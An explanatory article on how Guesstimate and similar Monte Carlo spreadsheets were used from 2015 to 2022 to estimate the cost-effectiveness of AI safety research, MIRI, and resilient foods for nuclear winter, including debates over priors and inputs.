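# Guesstimate models of AI risk, AI safety cost-effectiveness and longtermist interventions

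## How the models work and where they came from, 2015 to 2016

Guesstimate is a free web spreadsheet whose cells can hold a range of possible values instead of a single number. Since 2016, people in the effective altruism movement and on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, have used it to estimate what a dollar spent on AI safety achieves. Effective altruism tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and AI safety is work to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. The same people have built similar models for other longtermist projects, which aim to protect the long-term future. The outcome at stake is usually an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential.

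Nobody can measure how much a research grant lowers the chance of extinction, so the models rely on Fermi estimates, which are rough answers reached by splitting a question into factors, guessing each one and multiplying. The textbook example estimates the number of piano tuners in a city from the number of pianos and the number one tuner can service. For AI safety, the factors include the probability of an AI catastrophe and the number of people already working to prevent one.

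### What a product of point guesses hides

Suppose someone is 90% confident that an input lies between 1 and 100, with a 5% chance that it is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. If the true value could as easily be ten times a middle guess as a tenth of it, the natural choice is a lognormal distribution, which is skewed, covers only positive values and has a mean above its median. The median here is 10, and the mean is about 27 (10 × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(10)/1.645 ≈ 1.40). There is roughly a three-quarters chance that the true value is below the mean, and the top 5% of the distribution accounts for about 40% of the mean. Entering 10 as a single best guess therefore understates the expected value by almost two thirds.

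Multiplying inputs widens the gap between the median and the mean. Three independent inputs of this kind have a median product of 1,000 and a mean product of about 18,900. The product's 90% interval runs from about 19 to 54,000. Multiplying the three low ends together, and the three high ends together, would give a range of 1 to 1,000,000, which is much too wide because all three inputs would rarely be extreme in the same direction at once.

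FlowingData's *An uncertain spreadsheet for estimates* (2016) quoted Guesstimate's launch text, which called it "quite incorrect" to treat each unknown as an exact mean, or to multiply the worst cases together and the best cases together. This slightly overstates the problem with means, since the product of the means of independent inputs is exactly the mean of their product. But people tend to enter a middling value, which for a skewed quantity is closer to the median, and a single number doesn't show the spread. The rule also fails for division, because the mean of 1/x is not one over the mean of x, and AI safety models routinely divide by uncertain quantities.

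Lognormal distributions appear often in these models because, as Giving What We Can's *Making practical estimates in cases of large uncertainty* explains, a product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, and by the central limit theorem a sum of many independent terms tends towards a normal distribution.

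### Cells, arrows and samples

Ozzie Gooen, a programmer in the effective altruism movement, released Guesstimate as a public beta on 30 December 2015, about four months after he quit his job to build it. In *Guesstimate*, Gooen (2015) observed that effective altruists try to maximise expected value from very uncertain inputs but rarely calculate how uncertain the output is. The software for doing so was mostly expensive Excel plugins and statistical programming packages, and the resulting models were hard to share.

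A Guesstimate model is a grid of named cells. Each cell's value can be a plain number, a range such as "1 to 100", a pasted list of data or a formula that refers to other cells. Arrows show which cells feed into which, although a reader may have to switch them on. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post with a Guesstimate model behind it, thought the link led to the wrong model and was told that the tool hides dependencies by default. According to Guesstimate's *Input Types*, the endpoints of a normal or lognormal range are its 5th and 95th percentiles, while a uniform range has hard limits. An entry such as "1 of 5" produces a beta distribution, which suits probabilities because it stays between 0 and 1.

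Guesstimate uses Monte Carlo simulation. The program draws a random value for every input, computes the result, repeats this many times and records the spread. Guesstimate's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each uncertain cell holds 5,000 samples. To multiply X by Y, the program multiplies the first sample of X by the first sample of Y, the second by the second, and so on, and the 5,000 products form the distribution of the answer. This works for almost any formula, but it is less precise when distributions have long tails. For the product of three ranges above, the mean of 5,000 samples has a standard error of about 27%, because a few very large draws determine the mean, while the median is much more stable.

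When Guesstimate launched, Gooen was still planning a sensitivity analysis (Boing Boing, 2015). Guesstimate's *Analysis Mode* describes the version that followed, which draws a small scatter plot on each input cell, with samples of that input on one axis and samples of the chosen output on the other. The input most strongly correlated with the output contributes most to the output's uncertainty, so it is the one to research first. In the worked example, which estimates that Boston has 190 to 2,400 piano tuners, that input is the proportion of single people who own pianos. The plots can mislead in speculative models because they depend on the ranges the modeller entered. An overconfident guess with a narrow range appears to add little uncertainty, and a factor the modeller forgot has no plot.

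Guesstimate still works in 2026, but its development has ended. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which Gooen started in 2019, took it over and also built Squiggle, a programming language for the same kind of estimate. Gooen announced in June that he was leaving for Google DeepMind (*QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, 2026). Guesstimate will get hosting and security updates but no major changes, and QURI has funding for at least four years of basic upkeep.

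### The Global Priorities Project tool

The structure of the later AI models is older than Guesstimate. In August 2015 the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, put a small calculator on its website. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Centre for Effective Altruism supplied the method, and Daniel Dewey, an AI safety researcher, helped program the calculator and announced it. It was a web page with some JavaScript, and it took single numbers as inputs.

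*How much does work in AI safety help the world* (Dewey and Cotton-Barratt, 2015) calculates the probability that one more person joining the field would avert an existential catastrophe. Hardly anyone has a direct intuition about that probability, so the user estimates three other quantities: the total existential risk from highly capable AI, allowing for all the safety work that will happen anyway; the size of the safety research community by the time such systems exist; and the percentage of bad scenarios that doubling that community would avert.

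Adding one person to a community of 1,000 is a thousandth of a doubling. If a doubling would avert a quarter of the bad scenarios, one person averts about 1 in 4,000 of them. Under strictly logarithmic returns, where every doubling of effort buys the same progress, the newcomer adds log₂(1 + 1/1,000), or 1.44 thousandths, of a doubling. The simpler estimate is therefore off by less than half, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. It also captures a more important effect, that each additional person contributes less as the field grows.

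Dewey and Cotton-Barratt expected the answer to be right only to within a few orders of magnitude. They also offered a benchmark that doesn't require guessing the number of future lives. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they seem to have a good deal of influence over the future. Anyone whose estimate is much below 1 in 10 billion can therefore probably find a better use for their share of that influence.

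One early user replied that he was now confused about the total risk and the effect of a doubling instead of the original question, though he conceded that this was still a reduction. Another thought that work done now is worth far more per person than work done near the end, so the eventual headcount is the wrong measure. The answer was that this probably distorts the result by less than a factor of ten, since a field that is larger at the end will mostly have been larger along the way too, but that the calculator does ignore early research's power to steer a field and problems that people must solve one after another. The Global Priorities Project also proposed a fuller model of the marginal cost-effectiveness of AI safety (the good done by the next dollar rather than the average dollar), with explicit diminishing returns and a joint probability distribution over scenarios. The Future of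 Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, recommended $119,670 for Cotton-Barratt's work on *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*.

Within seven hours of Gooen's launch post, a commenter there had rebuilt the calculation in Guesstimate and was inviting others to change the numbers.

### Dickens's formula, with his numbers

Michael Dickens, an effective altruist who wanted to decide where to donate, extended the Oxford framework in 2016 in a series of posts, *Quantitative Models for Cause Selection*. He worked in Excel, with macros, and later moved the model to a web app of its own. His value per dollar for AI safety research is

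a × (1/b) × c × d × e × (1/f)

Dickens gave most inputs as 80% intervals, narrower in coverage than Guesstimate's 90%. The middle values below are the midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

| Input | 80% range | Middle | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: probability of AI-related extinction | about 2% to 42% | 10% | Some data: a dozen survey answers, then a judgement that people are too optimistic |
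| b: size of the safety community when AGI arrives | 200 to 10,000 | 1,414 | Rough headcounts for 2016, projected forward by judgement |
| c: multiplier for adding a researcher | 0.5 to 3 | 1.22 | Judgement |
| d: share of bad scenarios averted by doubling research | 10% to 70% | 26% | Judgement of two people |
| e: value of the far future | very wide | 10⁴⁹ to 10⁵⁰ quality-adjusted life years, as his result implies | Speculation about space settlement and future minds |
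| f: cost per researcher | $70,000 to $150,000 | $102,000 | Judgement, though salaries could check it |

AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Dickens had little data for a. He read the answers off a plot from a survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, left out an answer of zero, calculated a geometric mean of 6.5% and raised it to 10%. For b, he knew of perhaps two dozen full-time safety researchers and about 30,000 AI researchers in total. The multiplier c accounts for the possibility that a new researcher displaces a later one or, conversely, attracts more people to the field. He said d was probably the hardest input to estimate. His own range was 5% to 50%, and Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, gave a quick guess of 20% to 95%. Dickens roughly averaged the two.

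The middle values, excluding e and f, give 0.10 × (1/1,414) × 1.22 × 0.26 ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, so one more researcher has about a 1 in 44,000 chance of averting extinction. That is about 230,000 times the Oxford benchmark. Dividing by f gives 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar, so a million dollars would lower the risk by about 0.02 percentage points.

The figure Dickens called the mean, 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, is the median, because it is the mean on the logarithmic scale. With his stated spread of 0.94 orders of magnitude, the ordinary mean is about ten times higher, near 1 in 4,000, and is the relevant figure for calculating expected value. Some of the excess is spurious because a lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so about 2% of draws for a and 4% of draws for d exceed 100%.

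His ranges also show which inputs contribute most to the uncertainty, as Guesstimate's scatter plots would. On a logarithmic scale, the size of the future community (b) accounts for half of the variance in the chance per researcher, the probability of extinction (a) for just over a quarter, and c and d for a little over a tenth each. The input most worth researching would therefore be b, a forecast of how many people will work in a field that had two dozen in 2016. Drawing the inputs independently also misses a possible correlation between a and b. Dickens noted that early AGI would mean a smaller community. If early AGI is also more dangerous, a tends to be high when b is low, and the average value of a researcher is higher than the formula gives.

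The range for the cost, f, looks like one year's salary and overheads, but b is the number of people at work when AGI arrives, which may be decades away. If adding a researcher means funding a thirty-year career, the result per dollar falls about thirtyfold.

As a check, Dickens built an alternative model that kept a but replaced b, c and d with the total hours of research needed to solve the problem, which he put between a million and a billion. He based the upper end on a comparison with all AI research to date, which he estimated at about 600 million hours. The alternative gave 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ per researcher-year, and he took the rough agreement as a small reason for confidence. The agreement is weak evidence, since he chose both sets of ranges and the two models share an input. With the far future and the cost included, his 80% interval ran from 5 × 10³⁷ to 3 × 10⁴¹ quality-adjusted life years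 per dollar. The factor e is common to everything that prevents extinction, so it cancels when such projects are compared with each other, but it almost entirely determines the result when the alternative is, say, malaria nets valued only for the lives they save now.

### Robust evidence and missing factors

Dickens distrusted numbers like 10⁴¹. *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* (Dickens, 2016) criticizes naive cost-effectiveness estimates for giving no extra weight to robust evidence and for often leaving out relevant factors.

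To give robust evidence more weight, he used a prior, a distribution of belief about how good interventions tend to be, set before looking at the estimate for any one of them. The prior was lognormal, measured in multiples of the direct benefit of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, and had a spread (σ₀) of half an order of magnitude. The more uncertain an estimate is, the less it shifts the prior. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate gets a weight of σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ²), where σ is the estimate's own spread. Dickens put σ for the amount of work that AI safety needs at 1.7. An estimate that uncertain gets a weight of 8%; with σ at 1 it would get 20%. If the estimate is ten orders of magnitude above the prior, a weight of 8% raises the median about sixfold, and a weight of 20% raises it a hundredfold.

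This can reverse a ranking. Dickens's naive estimate for AI safety research was a hundred times his estimate for animal advocacy, but after the adjustment animal advocacy ranked higher, at about 20,000 times GiveDirectly's direct effects, compared with 10,000 for AI safety. Omitted factors also affected the ranking. AI safety had ranked above animal advocacy in an early version that left out the bad outcomes of humanity's survival and some of the benefits of persuading people to care about animals.

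The adjusted figures depend heavily on the prior, which is a judgement. Dickens assumed that the median project aimed at the far future is 100 times as good as GiveDirectly. When he set every prior to 1, the figure for AI safety fell from 10,000 to 119. Ordinary mistakes could change the results as much. In May 2016 his best option was persuading AI researchers to care about animals, at 100,000 times GiveDirectly. In June he found an arithmetic error of several orders of magnitude, and the option dropped slightly below AI safety research.

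Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, went through the spreadsheet input by input in the comments. He objected that the prior discounted some kinds of evidence and not others. On b and c, he pointed out that Dickens assumed the safety community would grow many times over but that early field-building would have very little effect on its later size, and he wondered whether the multiplier was meant to cover only one year of work. He thought other values were wrong by orders of magnitude on Dickens's own premises. Dickens agreed with most of this and said he would change the spreadsheet.

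## The 2017 model of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In 2017, the year after Dickens published his series, the Oxford Prioritisation Project, a group of student volunteers, used models of this kind to decide who should get £10,000. The project ran from January to May with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Tom Sittler directed it and Jacob Lagerros was its secretary. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had supplied the method for the Global Priorities Project's calculator, could veto the final grant. One candidate was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation in Berkeley that worked on the mathematical theory of how to make very capable AI reliable.

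The project turned to models only after its members had ranked the charities they favoured on 19 February, five weeks in. The vote ended in a three-way tie between MIRI, the Against Malaria Foundation and the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. The members had spent the previous four days reading each other's reasons, and nobody had changed their mind. In *Oxford Prioritisation Project*, Sittler was uneasy that MIRI had done so well when the full team had hardly discussed it, and suspected that people were deferring to whoever seemed to know most. He asked each member to build a very simple model of their favourite charity's impact, without using the internet or their own earlier notes.

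The team based its grant decision on models it built in the last few weeks of the project, while members were dropping out; four of the nine had left by the end. It modelled each of four shortlisted charities separately, using Guesstimate for MIRI. Lagerros thought that a single session of about six hours, spent settling the final inputs, might have been as productive as the first few weeks combined.

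### Risk and cost

In outline, a donation pays for part of a researcher's career, the research adds to MIRI's chance of solving its research agenda, solving it makes an AI catastrophe less likely, and avoiding a catastrophe allows people to live who otherwise never would.

A later account of the model gives the probability of an AI catastrophe as 1.3% to 7%. If that range is the 90% interval of a lognormal distribution, the median is 3% and the mean is about 3.4%. Replacing this estimate with Dickens's middle value of 10% would roughly triple the value of a donation, which is a small change by the standards of these models.

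The model put the cost of a researcher's whole career at $1 million to $3 million, whereas Dickens's cost input covers one year. At 2017 exchange rates, £10,000 was about $13,000, or roughly 0.7% of the cost of a career. Going from one end of the range to the other changes the result only threefold, and anyone can check the range against salaries. Nearly all the argument on the effective altruism forum was about the other two inputs, the chance that MIRI solves its agenda and the size of the future population.

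### Eighteen per cent or one in a million

The model represented MIRI's chance of solving its research agenda as a Beta(10, 45) distribution, which has a mean of 18% and a 90% interval from about 10% to 27%. The distribution was based on several rough estimates, including a figure of 1% a year that was described in the post as "pretty made up".

A sceptical commenter asked why that figure couldn't be one in a million. The reply was that the model didn't use the 1% directly, and that the overall mean of 18% seemed reasonable. A 1% chance each year comes to 18% after twenty years. The commenter looked at the model again and still objected. If the result is proportional to this input, replacing 18% with one in a million cuts the value of a donation about 180,000-fold.

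The sceptic argued that MIRI's problems were probably harder than almost any of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. Some might be as hard as settling whether P equals NP, the central open question about what computers can do efficiently. Academic mathematicians had worked on the Poincaré conjecture for a century before a mathematics professor solved it, so the sceptic saw little reason to expect success from a small team outside academia.

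The main reply appealed to base rates. Researchers solve the questions they set themselves far more often than one time in a million, even if that figure is the chance per year. This is true, but the comparison with ordinary research is generous to MIRI, because people tend to choose questions they expect to finish, while MIRI had chosen its questions because it thought the answers were necessary.

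The sceptic's comparison with the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems allows a stricter test. By 2017, seventeen years after the institute announced the prizes, mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems, or 14%. Suppose MIRI's problem is equally hard and MIRI can put in a thousandth of the field's effort. If the chance of success is proportional to effort, MIRI's chance is about 1 in 7,000, which is still 140 times the sceptic's figure. But an agenda contains several problems. If MIRI has to solve two that are this hard, and the outcomes are independent, the chance falls to about 1 in 49 million. So the disagreement is partly about whether solving the agenda means finding one important result or all of them.

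The Poincaré conjecture is also a weaker example for the sceptic than it first appears. Grigori Perelman, who proved it, worked largely alone, posted his proof online without submitting it to a journal and turned down the prize.

The sceptic also distrusted a lopsided distribution and would have started from a symmetric one, such as a uniform distribution. That change would have weakened the sceptic's case by making MIRI look almost three times better, because any symmetric distribution between 0 and 1 has a mean of 50%.

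Beta(10, 45) is too narrow. Someone who initially considered every success rate equally likely, and then saw nine of 53 comparable research agendas succeed, would end up with exactly this distribution. It gives a chance of only about one in six billion that the true rate is below 1%. Nobody had evidence like that about MIRI. The Global Priorities Project had written about this kind of case, where nobody knows how hard a problem is even to within an order of magnitude. One simple way to represent such ignorance is to treat each order of magnitude as equally likely. For example, if the agenda needs between 10 and 10 million researcher-years, ten people working for twenty years supply 200, which gives them a 22% chance of success. If the range starts at 1,000 instead, they have no chance.

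For a donor who cares about expected value, though, this disagreement matters less than the factor of 180,000 suggests. Someone who gives the sceptic's figure a 90% chance of being right and the original figure 10% gets an average of 1.8%, which cuts the result tenfold. To cut it a thousandfold, they would have to be 99.9% sure of the sceptic's view.

MIRI's own expectations for its research don't settle the question. MIRI (2016) predicted sizable progress in logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements) and in naturalized induction (how a reasoner should learn about a world that contains it). It predicted only limited progress in Vingean reflection (how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself), which it had made a lower priority, partly because it was less sure that easy gains remained. It had seen no major theoretical breakthrough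 in that area since late 2012. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended $500,000 for MIRI in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research, and said that it and others had found the work hard to assess.

Later events slightly favour the sceptic. MIRI (2024) repeats its December 2020 judgement that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed". That push was not the same as the agenda in the model. Even if it had been, its failure would shift the odds towards the sceptic's figure by a factor of only 1.2, because failure was 82% likely on the Oxford figure and practically certain on the sceptic's.

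The sceptic also asked whether MIRI could produce a provably safe design and see it in use before Google, Microsoft or a major government built something else. He or she doubted that the chance was even one in a billion. Another commenter asked whether this included cases where MIRI passes a key insight to Google, which then builds something safer. That route is much easier than building the system itself, but it also requires someone at Google to listen, which a probability of solving the agenda doesn't cover.

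### The size of the future

Another commenter thought the model was much too pessimistic, because its upper bound for the future population was about ten orders of magnitude below the most conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The commenter thought this gap made all the other uncertainty look trivial. But Bostrom has given figures as low as 10¹⁶ lives, for a humanity that stays on Earth for another billion years, so the commenter must have been using his estimates for the settlement of space.

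Someone suggested that colonising the local supercluster of galaxies might be very improbable. The commenter replied that even a one-in-a-million chance would reduce the ten-order-of-magnitude gap by only six orders, leaving the result 10,000 times higher than the model's. The commenter thought any analysis of this type should allow at least a 0.1% chance of more than 10⁵⁰ human life-years, which makes the expected number at least 10⁴⁷.

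If the result is proportional to both disputed inputs, one objection would make it 180,000 times lower and the other 10 billion times higher, a span of 15 orders of magnitude. Accepting both objections would make MIRI about 55,000 times better than the model's estimate.

The risk of later catastrophes is a better defence of the lower population figure than the improbability of space travel. Preventing one catastrophe secures a long future only if humanity also survives the later ones. With a constant 1% risk of extinction per century, humanity would last another 10,000 years on average. Ten billion people would live 10¹⁴ life-years in that time, far fewer than 10⁵⁰. *Causes and uncertainty*, a later set of reports by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, concluded that the value of reducing existential risk is astronomical only "under a select few assumptions" about population growth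 and later risks. This weakens the commenter's argument but does not answer it, because even a 0.1% chance that those assumptions hold is enough for them to dominate an average.

The students' shortlist wasn't limited to existential risk, so they couldn't let the population cancel out the way Dickens's factor for the far future sometimes did.

### Combining the results with a prior

Like Dickens, the students also combined each result with a prior that made extreme effectiveness unlikely for any charity, instead of just picking the charity with the highest estimate. MIRI's result was very uncertain, so it hardly moved the prior.

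A made-up example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the prior's median is 1 unit of good per pound, with a spread of half an order of magnitude. Charity A's model gives 10 units with a spread of 0.3 orders of magnitude, and charity B's gives 1,000 units with a spread of 2. Each figure counts in proportion to its precision, which is one over the square of its spread. The precision of the prior is 4, that of A's estimate is 11.1 and that of B's is 0.25. On a logarithmic scale the prior is at 0, A's estimate is at 1 and B's is at 3, so the combined figures are

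A: (4 × 0 + 11.1 × 1) / 15.1 = 0.74, or 5.4 units

B: (4 × 0 + 0.25 × 3) / 4.25 = 0.18, or 1.5 units

B's estimate was a hundred times higher than A's, yet B ends up well below A. To overtake A, B would need an estimate more than 12 orders of magnitude above the prior. The two spreads are realistic. *On Priors*, a post about how to choose such a distribution, uses spreads of 0.3 for the Against Malaria Foundation and 2 for work on existential risk.

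The ranking depends on how wide the prior is:

| Spread of the prior, in orders of magnitude | Charity A, combined median | Charity B, combined median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 32 |

Expected value comparisons use means rather than medians, and B's mean is already higher than A's at a spread of 1, with 33 units to A's 10.

This bears on an objection that a reader raised after the project announced its decision. The reader thought that a donor who has found an excellent malaria charity, and then hears for the first time how many people could live in the future, ought to conclude that they might have been looking in the wrong area altogether. Under the students' method, the donor treats the new argument as one more very uncertain estimate, the prior outweighs it, and the donor carries on as before. The reader found this implausible, because the point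 of the argument is that an outsized impact is more likely than the donor had supposed. In the table's terms, the argument is a reason to widen the prior.

*On Priors* appeals to the opposite intuition, that $1 for AI safety could not be worth as much as $94 quadrillion for GiveDirectly, even counting only the direct effects of the cash, and calls for a prior that rules out such ratios. A commenter replied that AI safety was a red herring, because such a prior implies that the future won't be both big and open to influence, and so would also dismiss asteroid defence.

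The reader and the commenter seem right that a general prior about charities shouldn't be applied to the size of the future. Donors know that most charities have modest effects and that enthusiasts exaggerate them. That is a good reason to doubt that £10,000 does much for MIRI's chance of success, but it isn't evidence about how long humanity will last. Applying the prior only to the reduction in risk would keep the useful scepticism without shrinking the population figure, so the students would have had to defend that figure openly.

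A critic had shown on Dickens's spreadsheet that the method can also lower a charity's score when its estimated impact rises. Dickens estimated that between 500 million and 2 billion people would switch to cultured meat if they could buy it. Raising the upper figure to 6 billion should have helped the Good Food Institute, but it lowered the charity's final score from 9,375 to 1,855, because the wider range made the estimate count for less. Rethink Priorities also later noted how hard it is to compare estimates from very different models by updating a prior on them.

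A charity therefore does better if its modeller understates the uncertainty. In the example above, widening A's spread from 0.3 to 0.8 cuts its combined figure from 5.4 to 1.9, almost the same as B's. The effect matters for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good and was also on the shortlist. The students valued each career change it caused relative to a pledge to give away 10% of one's income. One commenter pointed out that they had given the career changes the same spread as the pledge, although some changes are far riskier than others. Someone replying for 80,000 Hours agreed that the spread should be larger. Another commenter also doubted the average, because the model implied that each of the best career changes was worth more than $500,000 in donations.

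### The grant

The £10,000 went to 80,000 Hours. A team member later said that the final estimates for the four charities differed by two orders of magnitude.

The models covered only the shortlisted charities, and the shortlisting was much less systematic than the modelling. The two organisers, Sittler and Lagerros, explain in their *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review*, written that October, that they had meant the whole team to pick the charities with the highest expected impact. When the team began to break up, they chose the four themselves, based partly on hunches about impact and partly on which charities would be interesting to model. They then found the Good Food Institute too difficult to model and replaced it with Animal Charity Evaluators, which looks for effective ways to help animals.

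The models reached some of the people best placed to use them. EA Newsletter (2017) mentioned all four in an issue that went to 41,477 subscribers. In *June 2017 Newsletter*, Bensinger (2017) pointed MIRI's supporters to the model of their organisation. David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, later reused the MIRI model. Even so, Sittler and Lagerros believed that few people had read the models, and no more than ten came to hear the decision. They described the models as extremely speculative and as the most useful thing the project had produced. They advised anyone who repeated the exercise to start building models on the first day.

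They were less sure that the project had been worthwhile. The two of them had worked on it for about 800 hours, and a commenter calculated that they could have doubled the £10,000 by taking jobs at £12.50 an hour and donating their pay. Sittler guessed, with low confidence, that the project had done slightly more harm than good, mainly because it was stressful and took time from his studies.

A commenter on the MIRI post asked whether anyone had modelled other ways to reduce the risk, such as convincing prospective AGI researchers that the technology was dangerous. MIRI now works mainly on policy and public communication, and argues for an international halt to the development of AI smarter than people, which is closer to what the commenter suggested.

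## Comparing AI safety with other ways of spending, 2017 to 2023

In October 2017 David Denkenberger took the Oxford students' AI model and built a second model beside it in Guesstimate, to test whether preparing for a worldwide famine could protect the long-term future as cheaply as AI safety research does. The famine would follow a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, in which smoke from burning cities could block the sun for five to ten years. The world stores about half a year's food, and storing enough for everyone would cost tens of trillions of dollars. Denkenberger instead proposed spending about $100 million on resilient foods that people could produce without sunlight, such as mushrooms, bacteria fed on natural gas, and protein extracted from leaves.

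Denkenberger has a stake in the result because he co-founded and directs the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which works on these foods, and he gives it half his income. A grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism paid for the analysis.

### From nuclear war to a lost future

The model multiplies a chain of probabilities and then asks how much of the resulting risk $100 million would remove.

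| Input | 90% interval | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war, per year | 0.02% to 7% | A 2013 paper on wars that start because one side wrongly thinks it is under attack |
| Agriculture collapses, given such a war | 6% to 40% | Denkenberger's own paper, with the range widened |
| Civilisation collapses, given that agriculture does | 45% to 85% | Informal polls of about 10 people at each of two conferences in 2016 |
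| Civilisation never recovers | 0.3% to 30% | A show of opinion from about 20 people at a conference in Gothenburg in 2017, adjusted by Denkenberger |
| Foods prevent the collapse, with preparation as it stood | 1.2% to 8% | Denkenberger's own paper |
| Foods prevent the collapse, after planning and research | 35% to 75% | Denkenberger's own paper |
| Cost of the planning and research | $25 million to $190 million | Denkenberger's own paper |
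| Years for which the preparation stays useful | 5 to 50 | Denkenberger's own paper |

The middle values of the first four inputs are about 0.37%, 15%, 65% and 3%. Multiplying them gives an annual chance of about 1 in 90,000 that a nuclear war permanently ends civilisation. The model's mean is much higher, about 1 in 5,000, because the ranges are so skewed.

Preparation raises the chance that the foods work from roughly 3% to 55%, so it removes about half of this risk for 20 years on average. This reduces existential risk by 0.0002 × 0.52 × 20, or about 0.2 percentage points, which is 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per dollar at a cost of $100 million. Denkenberger's mean is slightly higher, at 3 × 10⁻¹¹, because samples with low preparation costs raise the average of 1/cost.

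He also modelled smaller shocks that cut world food production by about a tenth, such as a regional nuclear war or a large volcanic eruption. These could starve the poor and set off wider conflict, but they added about a tenth as much to the result as full-scale nuclear war.

The least reliable input is the chance that civilisation never recovers from a collapse. No global civilisation has ever collapsed, so this chance can't be estimated from past cases. It comes from the opinions of twenty people in Gothenburg, and the result is proportional to it. If the true chance is 0.3%, the bottom of the range, the middle estimate for nuclear war falls tenfold.

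### The same dollar at three margins

For AI safety, the borrowed model gave a mean of 8 × 10⁻¹² per dollar. This is the value of a dollar once $3 billion has gone into the field, a total Denkenberger guessed from the roughly $1 billion that OpenAI already had. On average over the whole $100 million, foods looked more than three times as good as AI safety. But a donor deciding where to put the next dollar needs a marginal figure, which he estimated by assuming logarithmic returns.

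If the benefit of spending S dollars is k × ln(S), the next dollar is worth k/S. Denkenberger put spending on resilient foods up to 2017 at just under $1 million, mostly volunteers' time. Raising the total from $1 million to $100 million adds k × ln(100), or 4.6k, which averages k/21.5 million per dollar. The first of those dollars is worth k/1 million, or 21.5 times the average, and the last is worth k/100 million, or a little over a fifth of the average. With an average of 3 × 10⁻¹¹, the first dollar is worth about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the last about 6 × 10⁻¹². Denkenberger's figures were 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 4 × 10⁻¹², because his spreadsheet put the last dollar at about a sixth of the average. By his numbers, the next dollar for foods in 2017 was about 60 times as good as a dollar for AI safety, and the hundred-millionth was half as good as a dollar for AI safety.

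The factor of 60 depends on what counts as money already spent. Denkenberger noted that companies might easily have spent tens of millions of dollars on mushrooms and gas-eating bacteria for commercial reasons. If that counts as $30 million, and a further $100 million still buys the same total benefit, the next dollar is worth about 7 × 10⁻¹¹, only nine times the AI figure. He replied that some of the most valuable steps were cheap and nobody had taken them, such as planning how to tell national leaders about these foods in a crisis.

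The comparison also values an extra dollar for AI at the total funding the field will eventually reach, but an extra dollar for foods at the total so far. If other donors were going to bring foods up to $100 million anyway, an extra dollar in 2017 would be worth closer to the last-dollar figure. It would still speed up the work somewhat, which matters because the war could happen that year, but the figure of 60 would overstate that benefit.

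Denkenberger was surprised that the AI estimate was less uncertain than the one for foods. Its 90% interval ran from 4 × 10⁻¹³ to 4 × 10⁻¹¹, a factor of 100, while the interval for foods spanned a factor of 2,000. He suspected that the AI model was overconfident, pointing to its narrow range for the chance of an AI catastrophe, but he did not change it. Part of the apparent advantage of foods came from their wider interval, because widening a lognormal distribution raises its mean even if the median stays the same. A lognormal distribution with the median of the AI estimate and the spread of the food estimate would have a mean of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, twice the mean for foods.

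### Surveys, Sandberg and the journal article

Denkenberger's 2018 update, *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, adds the share of samples in which foods are more cost-effective than AI safety, a measure less sensitive to a few extreme draws. It also counts more ways a catastrophe could damage the future, such as a traumatised world becoming totalitarian or passing on worse values to an AGI that locks them in.

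Denkenberger sent a survey to 31 researchers who study global catastrophes, and seven answered, including himself. On average they thought that a full-scale nuclear war would destroy 17% of the long-term future's value, whereas the averages of the 2017 inputs imply a loss of about 1%. The survey mean was also higher than Denkenberger's own estimate. Mainly because the estimated loss was larger than in 2017, foods improved about tenfold relative to AI safety, even though he had also doubled the AI model's result by replacing some distributions that allowed negative probabilities.

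A commenter objected to the 7% upper bound for the annual chance of nuclear war, which would mean a war every 14 years. At that rate, the chance of avoiding one for 72 years is about 0.5%. Denkenberger agreed that the historical record would cut off the top of the range. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who filled in his own version of the model, had already used a distribution based on that record.

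*Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to catastrophes that knock out electricity, such as an extreme solar storm or a coordinated cyberattack. The preparations include a shortwave radio network and plans for farming without industrial fertiliser. One version of the model, based partly on a poll at an effective altruism conference, gave 88% confidence that the thirty-millionth dollar spent on these preparations would be more cost-effective than spending on AI safety. Sandberg's version gave 50%. Both gave about 99% for the next dollar, largely because they assumed that hardly anyone had spent money on the preparations yet.

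The main article on foods followed in a peer-reviewed journal. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, built both versions in Guesstimate and then rebuilt them in Analytica, a commercial program, to draw 32,000 samples instead of 5,000. This table shows how many times as much good a dollar for foods does as a dollar for AI safety, with the confidence that foods are better:

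| Version | Last of the $100 million | Average | Next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.5 | 3 | 60 |
| 2018, with survey | 3 (60%) | 15 (80%) | 300 (90% to 95%) |
| 2022, with survey | 6 (84%) | 20 (92%) | 400 (98%) |
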